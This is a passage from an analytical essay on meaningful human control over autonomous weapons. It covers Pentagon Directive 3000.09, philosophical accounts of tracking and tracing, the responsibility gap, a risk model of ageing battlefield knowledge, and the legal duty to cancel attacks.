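Lena Trabucco, a specialist in AI and international law, is closer to the first school. In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the American military academy, she writes that the law of war doesn't explicitly require human control, but does require any weapon to comply with existing obligations. She therefore finds little new in Article 36's original list. Commanders already have a legal duty to inform themselves before an attack. Accountability is important, but she thinks it comes after the attack and has no effect on how the weapon performs. Requiring a person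 to authorise each engagement would secure control, but it would also remove the advantage of an autonomous weapon.

She dismisses accountability too quickly. A commander who expects an investigation will probably choose a smaller search area and a shorter flight, and those limits do affect how the weapon performs.

### Appropriate levels of human judgment

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, is the best-known official version of the view that control depends on what people do before release. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers to make sure that the people using these weapons could apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text and kept the phrase. An official described the new version as "a clarification, not a major change", according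 to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. Horowitz, then at the Pentagon, said that the directive sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon, Breaking Defense (2023) reported.

The Pentagon has not clearly defined "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguities in the 2012 version. The vagueness is deliberate, however. American diplomats explained in 2016 that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon's operating environment, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Just Security, July 2026).

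The requirements that accompany the phrase are more specific. Testers must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. They need enough confidence that it will work as expected and complete its engagements within a period, an area and other limits consistent with the commander's and operator's intentions. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within those limits, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and displays, which should show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

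The directive's requirement that a weapon stop or request human input extends further beyond release than its other requirements. A weapon that no one can contact can still meet this requirement if it can stop by itself.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development starts, and again from three before the forces receive them. A substantial change to the algorithms, mission, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures can require new approval. This rule is useful because a test against last year's jamming may be a poor guide to how the weapon will behave against this year's.

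Some weapons don't need the senior review, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases, vehicles and ships by engaging only objects, such as incoming missiles. So even American policy gives some weight to supervision after release. The directive doesn't apply to mines or unguided munitions, so it doesn't cover the bullet or the anti-tank mine, two of the examples that defenders of autonomous weapons rely on most.

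The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a critical notice from a privacy group, dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. The 2023 version was still current in July, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

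The memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, but it also calls for "controllable" systems. It defines a system as controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and correct it as needed. People can monitor and correct a system only while it is running. If the Pentagon wrote this definition into the directive and applied it strictly, a weapon out of contact would not count as controllable.

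A bill in the Senate could have a similar effect. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Armed Services Committee completed on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and, for the first time, specify in some detail what that involves. Weapons would have to allow human operators to supervise them, include a means of intervention or termination, and keep records of how they selected targets. A timer might count as a means of termination, but it is hard to see how anyone could supervise a munition that sends no data back.

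The draft would also make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, but this year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If control depends on what people find out before release, that cut would also reduce control.

### Control without judgment

At the UN talks, American diplomats have argued against making "control" the standard. In a working paper of August 2018, the United States proposed that the aim should be for machines to carry out the intentions of commanders and operators. It also distinguished control over a weapon from judgment over the use of force. An operator might control every aspect of a weapon but exercise little or no judgment if he pressed a button by reflex whenever it recommended a strike. Conversely, a commander who studies an area, chooses a munition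 and sets its limits may exercise a great deal of judgment over an attack that he can't influence once it has begun.

Roff and Moyes used nearly the same example of a person pressing a button to show what control is not. Neither side thinks pressing the button is enough, so the dispute is partly about words. The American paper uses "control" to mean the ability to operate the machine, whereas Article 36 added "meaningful" to include understanding and judgement.

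They disagree about whether judgement before release is sufficient, and the American emphasis on intent makes it easier to think so. Intent is a good test of the machine, and engineers can check whether a weapon does what its user meant it to do. Automation often helps a weapon pass this test. A bomb that corrects for wind, for example, leaves less for the pilot to do and is more likely to land where he wanted it. But a commander may form his intention carelessly, or without knowing that a clinic has opened in the area. The weapon could then do exactly what he intended and kill people he had never thought about, so somebody must also examine the intention. The directive partly covers this by separately requiring anyone who authorises or operates a weapon to take appropriate care and obey the law of war.

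### A strike that many people plan

In a large air force, the person who releases a weapon often hasn't chosen its target. Horowitz and Scharre describe a strike on a fixed target that lawyers, staff officers and commanders have approved in advance. The pilot is responsible for carrying out the mission, but not for selecting the target. When aircraft support troops on the ground, a controller among those troops may make the main decision. Horowitz and Scharre hold each person responsible for their own part.

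Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who studied how armed forces select targets, bases her account on this division of labour. In a 2019 article she objected that the debate had narrowed to an operator and a weapon at the moment of firing. An F-16 pilot may drop a satellite-guided bomb through cloud, on coordinates that other people prepared, without ever seeing the target. If the pilot alone had to exercise meaningful control, much of ordinary air warfare would lack it. Ekelhof concludes that armed forces distribute control across the whole targeting process, and that anyone who looks only at the last step will miss most of it.

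The Dutch government had already adopted a similar idea. In 2015, two of its advisory bodies proposed that people should remain in the "wider loop" of decisions about an autonomous weapon, where they decide which targets it may attack, choose the weapon, plan where and when to use it, and estimate the harm to civilians. The Dutch definition of an autonomous weapon assumes that no one can stop the attack after launch, so on this account meaningful human control requires people in the wider loop but does not require anyone to approve or supervise the strike. The wider loop is close to Wood's policy loop, except that the Dutch had a military organisation in mind more than a single user.

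The table traces a hypothetical attack on enemy air defences through the six stages of NATO's targeting process. In one version, planners have located a fixed radar station, and in the other they send a loitering munition to look for mobile missile launchers.

| Stage | Who decides | Bomb on a fixed radar station | Munition that searches for launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Senior commander | To weaken the enemy's air defences | The same |
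| Target development | Intelligence staff, with legal advice | This building houses a military radar, so it is a lawful target | Launchers of this type are lawful targets, and some are probably in this area |
| Capabilities analysis | Weapons specialists | Which bomb to use, and how many civilians near the building it might harm | Which target profile to load, and what else in the area might match it |
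| Decision and assignment | Commander | To strike this building tonight | To search this area for two hours |
| Mission planning and execution | Aircrew or launch crew | Whether to release the bomb or turn back | Whether to launch; after that the software selects a launcher |
| Assessment | Analysts | Whether the radar still works | What the munition hit, and whether it was a launcher |

In the first version, no one knows everything, but everyone assesses the same building, and the commander can combine their findings before he approves the strike. In the second, they assess a type of object and an area, and nobody has assessed the particular launcher that the munition will hit.

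### The drone that didn't wait

Trabucco traces control further back, to the people who built the weapon. Her article opens with an invented scenario in which an armed Reaper drone, in a remote area, detects a vehicle carrying what it identifies as enemy forces. The drone predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, alerts its operators and requests permission to strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deciding. With one second left, the drone attacks, and six noncombatants die.

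Trabucco thinks it is a mistake to ask only whether the operator had meaningful control. She divides the life of a weapon into three stages. In design and development, engineers choose the type of system, set the boundaries of its behaviour and decide how it should respond to the unexpected. In operational planning, commanders decide whether to use the weapon in a particular environment. In her scenario, a campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas. The third stage is tactical planning and engagement, which most of the debate is about.

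In the scenario, someone other than the operator had decided beforehand that the drone could fire if no answer came. Trabucco doesn't say who, but it must have been a designer who built in that default or a commander who accepted it. With the opposite default, the same operator, thinking just as slowly, would have prevented the attack. An investigator who interviewed only the operator would probably miss the effect of the default.

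Designers also influence the decisions left to operators. Trabucco notes that operators may respond differently to a display reporting a 95 per cent probability that a target is hostile than to one stressing the one-in-twenty chance that it isn't, though both give the same information.

An organisation can change who decides without altering the weapon. According to Just Security, the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril can apparently carry out a whole mission unaided. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final choice to engage or abort. If so, a drone that could work as an autonomous weapon is semi-autonomous because its makers and users have chosen to run it that way. This supports the claim that institutions exercise control, but it also means that outsiders can't tell from the hardware how much control there is, and a commander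 under pressure might quickly relax the procedure.

Trabucco's account is more useful for locating control than for measuring it. She denies that control resides in any single stage, and that the three stages add up to meaningful control, which she calls a moving target. An investigator could use the stages to decide whom to question, but a government couldn't use them to decide whether to allow a weapon.

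### When the target turns up later

Critics of distributed control can object that everyone may do their part properly without anyone judging the strike. Engineers call a similar difficulty the problem of many hands. It usually comes up when people ask whom to blame afterwards, which philosophers discuss as the responsibility gap, but it also affects the decision itself. If the searching munition finds a launcher parked beside a school, the planners have approved launchers of that type and may have known about the school, but none of them has considered the two together. More planners wouldn't help, because the launcher wasn't there when they did their work.

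Just Security gives an example in which the planners did begin with particular targets. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. Under the Pentagon's definitions, this looks like a semi-autonomous attack on a specific target group that a person selected. But by the time the swarm arrives, the reconnaissance is twenty minutes old and the tanks have scattered to find cover. It is uncertain whether the drones may now hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Doing so would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed inside the area the brigade had set. If they then killed unlawfully, it would be unclear whether the commander who approved the original attack was responsible.

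In reply to the general worry, Horowitz and Scharre say that soldiers have always relied on decisions by others, and that this doesn't mean trusting them blindly or giving up one's own moral judgement. The pilot who bombs the radar station can reasonably rely on the analysts who identified it. However, when a munition finds its target after launch, there is no colleague's judgement of that target to rely on. When a target appears during an ordinary mission, as Horowitz and Scharre describe it, a pilot may have to decide personally in very little time, or a controller on the ground decides. Either way, someone with current information makes the judgement. No such person judges the target of a searching munition, so its defenders can't say that it only continues normal practice.

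Their better reply is that the commander who approves the search also judges the strikes that could result from it. He doesn't need to know which launcher the munition will find if he has good reason to think that a strike on any launcher in the area would be lawful. He might well have such a reason on an empty plateau. If the area included schools, he would need to keep the munition away from them or not send it. But this reply means that control can't be spread evenly over the organisation, because one person has to bring together what the analysts, lawyers and engineers know and decide on that basis. Horowitz and Scharre similarly say that meaningful control would in practice mean a clearly identifiable person who decides to use lethal force.

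The reply also works for the scattered tanks, provided someone planned for them. Under the directive, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within limits consistent with its users' intentions must stop or request operator input. But software can't check whether a formation is still the one the commander had in mind. Someone must turn that into a condition it can check, such as a maximum distance between tanks, and decide how many tanks may leave before the approval lapses. Devitt's advance control directives would be a natural place to record these choices. If no one has made them, the swarm's behavior will depend on what its designers provided for.

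A drone strike killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and no person seems to have selected the specific target. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) relays a New York Times investigation, according to which Russian operators directed the drone towards the station and artificial intelligence then selected the target. Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and investigators who examined the wreckage found a small Nvidia computer and software that appeared to recognise objects by sight. They believe the software picked out propane tanks.

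If they are right, perhaps nobody decided to hit those tanks. But the operators had chosen a petrol station, where anyone would expect to find civilians, so they could judge the risk to civilians before the software selected anything. This makes the case weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. The view that control is settled before release would be much harder to defend if a munition found the station by itself while searching an area where its planners expected only military fuel stores.

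## The view that the weapon must respond to human reasons

The accounts so far treat control as something people do, such as judging an attack, setting limits for a weapon or approving a plan. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) instead ask how far a weapon's behaviour depends on people's reasons. If a weapon would regularly strike despite good reasons not to, they don't regard it as under meaningful human control, even if a person launched it.

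### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from compatibilism, a disputed position in the philosophy of free will. It holds that people can be responsible for their actions even when genes, upbringing and circumstances explain those actions. The position is useful to them because it doesn't rest responsibility on a special power that only humans have. If responsibility did depend on such a power, it might disappear when people handed any part of a decision to a machine.

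The theory they adapt comes from the American philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who published an early version in *The Inevitable* (1992) and defined *guidance control* by two conditions in a 1998 book. The mechanism that leads to an action, normally the person's own deliberation, must respond to reasons and must belong to the person. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in danger in the street, know that he ought to help and still be unable to leave the house, so his mechanism doesn't respond to a reason he recognises. A brainwashed woman may respond to reasons, but through a mechanism that isn't hers. Someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter is still responsible for the result, because they chose to rely on the coin.

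A mechanism can be more or less responsive to reasons, and the 1992 version requires less responsiveness than the book. It requires only one possible situation in which the same kind of deliberation would lead the person to act differently for a good reason, while the book requires a sufficiently broad range of such situations.

A person can have guidance control over an outcome without being able to prevent it. In one of Fischer and Ravizza's examples, Sam decides to murder a mayor. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that would make him do it if he wavered. Sam doesn't waver, so the device never activates. Sam couldn't have prevented the mayor's death, yet he is plainly responsible for it, because he acted on his own deliberation.

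For the consequences of an action, they add that the process leading from the action to the result must be "sensitive to action", meaning that the result wouldn't have happened if the person had acted differently and nothing else had triggered it. In another example, Elizabeth has launched a missile at Washington. Joan can deflect it to a less crowded part of the city but can't keep it from hitting the city. She is responsible for which part it hits, but not for the bombing of Washington, which would have happened whatever she did.

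By this test, a rifleman can be responsible for a death even though he can't affect the bullet after firing it. So can someone who launches a munition that finds its own target, since the strike would not have happened without the launch. Both must also have known enough about what they were doing, a condition that Fischer and Ravizza mostly set aside.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven ask for more because they treat an autonomous weapon as part of the mechanism by which people decide, and that mechanism must respond to reasons. They appeal to the idea that human thinking extends into tools, as when someone relies on a notebook to remember things. A bullet, by contrast, is part of the process between action and result, which only has to depend on the action. Wood denies that weapons decide anything, so he would presumably treat an autonomous weapon like a bullet, and much of his disagreement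 with them follows from this difference.

### Tracking and tracing

The condition that replaces responsiveness is called tracking. A system under meaningful human control must be "responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if the belief would change with the facts, much as a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature. Suppose that a commander would call off a strike if there were children in the target area. Tracking then requires three things to be true:

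- if children were there, the system would register them
- if no children were there, it wouldn't register any
- if the facts gave people a reason to change the plan, the system's behaviour would change accordingly

These are claims about what would happen in other circumstances, so a good record isn't enough to establish them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the software had learned to detect the snow. It gave the right answers until it was shown a husky in the snow. A target profile learned from photographs could have the same fault, and its users might not notice until they used the weapon in a different landscape. A system doesn't have to be perfect to satisfy the tracking condition, but people have to decide how reliable it must be for a given purpose.

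The other condition, tracing, replaces ownership. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from cases in which we trace responsibility back to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing that he would drive.

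Tracing can fail even when people collectively have all the necessary understanding. Programmers may know exactly where a weapon goes wrong but assume that the commander is responsible for its use. The commander may accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because nobody has trained him properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that nobody has meaningful control in this case, because no one both understands the weapon and feels responsible for it.

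They also derive duties from tracing. A pilot who relies on a collision-avoidance system should check before take-off, or have others check, whether it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. Designers shouldn't make that check needlessly difficult.

### With or without a person in the loop

Neither condition requires anyone to approve or watch a strike. Tracking depends on how the system would behave, regardless of how many layers of software lie between a person and the effect. A commander who understood the weapon and its effects the night before an attack can satisfy the tracing condition.

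Having a person in the loop doesn't guarantee tracking or tracing. Someone who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on would press it for an ambulance too, so he adds nothing to tracking. He doesn't satisfy tracing either unless he knows how often the signal is wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that a person may be able to influence one part of the process but not a morally more important part.

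### A bullet, a missile and a Harpy

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't discuss bullets, but their conditions are easy to apply to one. The table compares a bullet with a homing missile and the Harpy.

| Munition | Tracking | Tracing | Does autonomy extend control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifle bullet | The bullet responds to nothing, but the rifleman can respond to what he sees until he fires | Easy: he knows what a bullet does | There is no autonomy, and control is possible without it |
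| Homing missile | It follows the chosen target, but ignores civilians who arrive nearby | The pilot must know when the seeker loses the target or switches to another | Yes, over whether the missile hits what the pilot chose |
| Harpy | It attacks radars of the right kind, but can't detect a reason to spare one of them | The user must know its rule and what is in the area | Only where such reasons are unlikely to arise |

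The bullet meets the requirement because the rifleman and his rifle form one system, and he looked at the target just before firing. The missile usually meets it too, if its flight is short. Whether the Harpy does depends on where it is used. Over an empty plateau, it responds to nearly every reason its user is likely to have. In a town, it would dive at a radar even if the radar stood on a school.

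On this account, a more responsive munition could be under more control than a bullet. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compares an expert archer, who waits for a lull in the wind, with a novice who shoots rashly and hopes. She then imagines an arrow with stabilisers that correct its flight. In her view, no human controls this arrow in flight, but it acts in line with human intent. She also considers a projectile that aborts by itself when a child walks into the target building. Preventing the harm seems just to her, but she leaves open whether the projectile would still be under meaningful human control.

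Tracking fairly clearly implies that the user has more control with the projectile than with a bullet that would hit the building regardless, provided he would have wanted to spare the child and knew that the projectile could abort for that reason. This supports the claim that autonomy can extend human agency better than the parity argument does, since that argument shows at most that nothing is missing after release.

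The comparison only works over similar flights, however. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reason to stop arises during one bullet flight in 10,000, and that the bullet never responds. Suppose that one arises during a fifth of a loitering munition's three-hour missions, and that the munition responds to 60 per cent of them. The chance that a reason to stop arises and the munition ignores it is then:

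bullet: 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001

loitering munition: 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08

The loitering munition is much more responsive than the bullet, but it is also 800 times as likely to continue despite a reason to stop. If its flight lasted only half a second, it would be less likely than the bullet to do this.

### Why the authors think autonomous weapons fail

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mostly side with the critics of autonomous weapons. They argue that existing robots can't follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that the law expects of soldiers, or adjust to everything that matters morally on a changing battlefield. Even a machine that could tell civilians from combatants would still have to distinguish ordinary civilians from those who seem to have joined armed resistance. They conclude that a robot that can start an attack without supervision in an unstructured environment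 is not under meaningful human control.

This conclusion applies only to an "unstructured environment". Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can gain control by changing the surroundings as well as the machine. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists might still be under control if it had its own lane. The military equivalent would be to use a weapon only where hard cases are unlikely, such as on the open sea. They accept that some defensive systems may already be both fully autonomous and under meaningful human control.

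Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven are less sure that armies will keep to such limits. Mark Roorda had argued that NATO's targeting procedures are enough, since commanders who follow them will use autonomous weapons only where the weapons behave as intended, and a commander who uses one elsewhere is clearly to blame. They agree with Roorda that a person can have control from a distance in space and time, but they doubt that a procedure ensures understanding. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including its accuracy, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Saxon expects this to add to a general's "already taxed mental capacity".

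This is an objection to relying on procedures alone, and better training might answer it. It leaves open the possibility that some commanders could satisfy tracing, especially with a simple weapon in a small area.

### The thermostat

Wood agrees that guidance control is a good starting point, and says the Delft account gives the idea of meaningful human control a solid philosophical grounding. But he thinks the account goes too far in making tracking a necessary condition.

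Wood's counterexample is the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72 degrees Fahrenheit (about 22 Celsius), and it switches the heating and cooling on and off to maintain that temperature. Suppose a colleague with a medical condition that makes cold rooms dangerous is coming to a meeting. Wood then has a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat can't detect this reason, yet Wood controls the thermostat.

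Someone might object that a thermostat is merely automatic, so Wood imagines a more sophisticated one that senses how warm he feels and learns to keep him comfortable. On the day of the meeting he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and the colleague suffers. Wood adds that he may be able to change the settings only early in the morning. He still thinks that the thermostat is under meaningful human control and that the fault is his own, perhaps because he forgot about his colleague.

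The thermostat may pass the Delft test, contrary to what Wood supposes. It responds to its owner's wishes, because the room would have been warmer if he had wanted it warmer and had chosen that setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that an indiscriminate weapon satisfies tracking when a commander knowingly uses it in an unlawful attack, because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though they are bad. If that is enough, a thermostat that responds to a forgetful owner's reasons should pass too.

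Later writers have tried to make the condition more precise. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, sets out to resolve an ambiguity in the framework. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026), which applies the framework to AI agents, discusses the view that a system must track normative reasons, which count for or against an action, and not only the motivating reasons that move its user. On that reading, the unlawful attack fails the tracking condition, contrary to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say. Wood's thermostat fails it too, which makes his example a real objection, since it seems odd to say that he doesn't control his own thermostat.

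It seems less odd when more is at stake. Suppose a nurse sets the temperature of a premature baby's incubator each morning, with no alarm and no way to change the setting before the next day. The nurse controls the incubator as Wood controls his thermostat, but few hospitals would consider that enough control. Wood could answer that the nurse has control and the hospital is negligent. The two sides would then agree on the facts and disagree about whether "meaningful" control requires a system that someone can correct or only one that carries out its settings.

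Wood's other objection is that "nowhere in international law" is there a rule that weapons must track reasons or adapt to new moral information, because nobody expects weapons to decide anything. He is right about the law, but the duty to cancel an attack does require somebody to respond to new information. A philosophical condition for control could also be correct even if no treaty contains it.

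### People and machines together

The best reply to both of Wood's objections is that the weapon doesn't have to do the tracking alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the operators and their displays as part of "the system", though in other passages they seem to require the robot itself to follow legal reasoning. *Meaningful human control* (2021), a later paper about designing AI systems, resolves this ambiguity by applying both conditions to a "human-AI system".

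The original paper's example of the difference is a fuel gauge that always shows 10 per cent more fuel than is in the tank. A crew that knows this can correct for it, so the crew and the gauge together track the fuel level. The same gauge will mislead a new crew that hasn't been told about the error.

Wood's anti-tank weapon, which can't tell tanks from bulldozers, is like that gauge. If there had been a building site in the area, a user who knew about the fault would have chosen another area or weapon. The attack therefore responds to bulldozers even though the weapon can't recognise them. This works only if the user knows about the site before release, but it means the law doesn't have to demand moral reasoning from a machine.

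Understood in this way, tracking is close to Wood's requirement that users foresee and narrow what a weapon may do. The two differ on facts that change after release. If a bulldozer drives into the area an hour after the weapon is released, the user can no longer respond unless he has a link to it, and the weapon can't respond at all. Wood would say the user still has control if he took sensible precautions. Supporters of tracking would say control over that strike has lapsed, unless the chance of such a change was small enough to ignore.

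The reply also has a weakness. If "the system" may include designers, lawyers and legislators, an army can probably find somebody whose reasons its weapon tracks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system may track immediate reasons perfectly while failing to track more distant ones. A Harpy may respond to an instruction to destroy radars but not to the aim behind it, which might be to weaken an air defence without killing people nearby. So anyone who claims that a weapon meets the requirement must first specify which reasons it has to track and whose reasons they are.

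### The responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted their conditions to prevent what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which a machine does something terrible and nobody can fairly take the blame. Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons would create such a gap. In his view, a war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He considered three candidates:

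- the designers, who built the weapon to act independently of them
- the officer who ordered its use, who couldn't control what it then did
- the machine, which nobody can punish

Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical because no one can fairly be held responsible for what they do. Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, quotes what he calls the classic statement of this argument. In that passage, Sparrow accepts that an army could insist on blaming its officers, but this would sometimes mean holding them responsible for "actions over which they had no control".

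Sparrow was thinking of machines that would act on reasons of their own, so his argument applies less well to a Harpy, which follows a fixed rule that its user can know. Several writers think people can be held responsible even for what more sophisticated weapons do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among the people in it. An army could also have a senior officer accept responsibility in advance for whatever its machines did. A court could then try that officer, but the officer might have had no influence on the attack.

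A better answer bases responsibility on the risk. Someone who releases a weapon knowing that it confuses bulldozers with tanks is responsible for endangering bulldozer drivers, whether or not he could have predicted a particular death. Burri's reply about commanders who use weapons in unsuitable conditions is similar. This answer doesn't cover deaths that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, but soldiers sometimes kill people by blameless accident with ordinary weapons too. Such accidents alone don't make a war unjust, so Sparrow's requirement is too strong if it covers every individual death.

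Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, would drop the idea of a responsibility gap. They call it incoherent and misguided, and think it distracts from control gaps. A control gap, in their sense, exists when the causal control an agent exercises falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. They propose a "duty of moral control" in response. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) proposes keeping part of the idea but dividing it into epistemic responsibility gaps and "control misalignments". Both proposals treat whom to blame and how much control there was as separate questions.

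### Responsible for the outcome or only for the risk

Defenders of autonomous weapons often treat responsibility and control as if one implied the other. Wood, for example, writes that will-extending systems preserve clear lines of both. But a drunk driver who loses control of his car is still responsible for the crash, because he knowingly put himself in that position. His responsibility shows only that he had a duty not to take the risk. A person can therefore be fully to blame for an outcome without having controlled what led to it.

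The drunk driver example also undermines Sparrow's argument that an officer can't fairly be blamed for a weapon's actions if he has no control over them. The officer can fairly be blamed if he could have foreseen the danger and launched the weapon anyway.

The same applies to the combatant whose weapon hits a bulldozer. Wood says that the combatant is responsible and that he controlled the weapon. Someone who thinks he released a weapon beyond his control would also hold him responsible, so his responsibility doesn't show which description is right. To decide, an investigator would have to find out whether the attack would have been different if the combatant had known about the bulldozer before launch, and whether he or the weapon could still have responded if the bulldozer arrived afterwards.

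## How long a decision made at release stays valid

Everyone in this debate agrees that a user must know enough about an area when he releases a weapon there, but they disagree about how long he may rely on that knowledge and leave the weapon unsupervised.

Devitt writes that control over a projectile depends on how long a decision takes to have its effect and what might change in the meantime. A decision may stay valid all day for an empty plateau but less than a minute for a market square. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), calls the "continuing validity" of the user's assumptions fundamental to whether an attack is lawful.

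### A model of ageing knowledge

A simple model shows how the risk grows. It is only an illustration, and all its figures are invented. Suppose that tractors enter an anti-tank weapon's search area at a steady rate, and that the weapon examines each one and sometimes mistakes it for a tank:

expected wrong engagements = arrival rate × area × time × chance of a false match

The chance of at least one wrong engagement is then:

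1 − e^(−expected wrong engagements)

If 0.02 tractors arrive per square kilometre per hour, an area of 10 square kilometres gets one every five hours on average. If the weapon mistakes one tractor in ten for a tank, the expected number of wrong engagements in a six-hour mission is 0.02 × 10 × 6 × 0.1 = 0.12, and the chance of at least one is about 11 per cent. The table gives the chance for other times and areas.

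| Area searched | 30 seconds | 30 minutes | 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre | 0.002% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 10 square kilometres | 0.02% | 1% | 11% |
| 100 square kilometres | 0.2% | 10% | 70% |

A user who wants a six-hour mission to carry the same risk as a half-hour one has to cut the area to a twelfth, from 10 square kilometres to about 0.8, or keep the area and use a weapon that makes a twelfth as many false matches per hour.

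The model also helps to explain why the accounts disagree. After six hours over 10 square kilometres, the chance of a wrong engagement is 11 per cent, but the chance that at least one tractor has entered the area is 70 per cent. The user launched because he knew the area was empty, and it probably no longer is. A commander might reasonably accept an 11 per cent risk for an important target, which is what matters to someone who thinks control consists in foreseeing and accepting a risk. But someone who thinks each attack needs a judgement about the actual circumstances will conclude from the 70 per cent figure that the judgement made at launch is no longer valid.

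The figures depend on some strong assumptions, including that there were no tractors in the area at release. A single tractor that the user overlooked has a 10 per cent chance of being hit, about the same as the risk from new tractors arriving over five hours. On a short mission, therefore, an overlooked tractor adds more risk than later arrivals do.

Arrival rates are rarely constant. If the user launches at four in the morning and ten times as many tractors begin to arrive at six, when the farmers start work, the risk of a wrong strike over six hours is 57 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if the rate stayed constant. Wrong strikes may also cluster, for example if the profile fits all the local tractors or if refugees arrive in a column.

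The model understates the risk from a munition that keeps flying over new ground. In twice the time, the munition covers twice the area, and its user's information about each part is on average twice as old when the munition gets there. If tractors that arrive tend to stay, the risk roughly quadruples. But the model overstates the risk from a munition with one warhead, which can hit only one wrong target, and hits none if it finds a real tank first.

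The model also leaves out changes in the target itself. Boulanin and colleagues give the example of a house that stops being a military objective when enemy soldiers leave it. A target's military value can change too. Destroying a bridge may help a great deal while an enemy column is approaching it, but very little once the column has crossed.

### The duty to cancel or suspend

The law of armed conflict accounts for such changes. Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The article doesn't specify who must do this. Ford, in *Autonomous Weapons and International Law*, cites a commentary that says the drafters left this out on purpose so that the duty would bind every commander with the authority to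 stop an attack, including senior commanders, who often have better intelligence than the troops fighting.

A headquarters might therefore learn that civilians have entered the area when nobody can send the weapon a new command. Lawyers disagree about what the duty requires in that case. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. On this reading, no one breaks the rule by failing to recall a weapon that has no communications link.

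Ford, an American army lawyer, gives the opposite case of a cruise missile with a video feed and a means of aborting. Its operator would have to watch the feed and abort if the expected harm changed significantly. Together, the two cases imply, oddly, that an army can avoid this duty by not installing such a link.

Other parts of Article 57 narrow this loophole. The duty of precautions covers the choice of weapon, and attackers must also take "constant care" to spare civilians. Ford reads "constant" as more than a one-time obligation, so on this reading a commander couldn't take care when deploying a weapon and then ignore it while it loitered for months. Boulanin and colleagues go further and think the user must be able to supervise and deactivate the weapon if there is a clear risk that events will invalidate the user's assumptions. They expect this to be necessary in "all but the most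 static and predictable" situations.

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook (2019), an American air force lawyer, rejects a requirement that there be a way to abort every attack quickly. Cook repeats Horowitz and Scharre's point that hardly any projectile has ever had one. This is a good argument against a rule for all weapons, but a weaker one against requiring it for a munition that flies for hours.

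The law is probably best read as allowing a weapon without a means of recall only when there is a reason to do without one. A commander who can choose between two suitable munitions, one with a link and one without, should be able to explain why he chose the one without. Enemy jamming might be a good explanation. This reading keeps the word "feasible" and doesn't outlaw artillery. It also prevents an army from escaping the duty just by buying simpler weapons.

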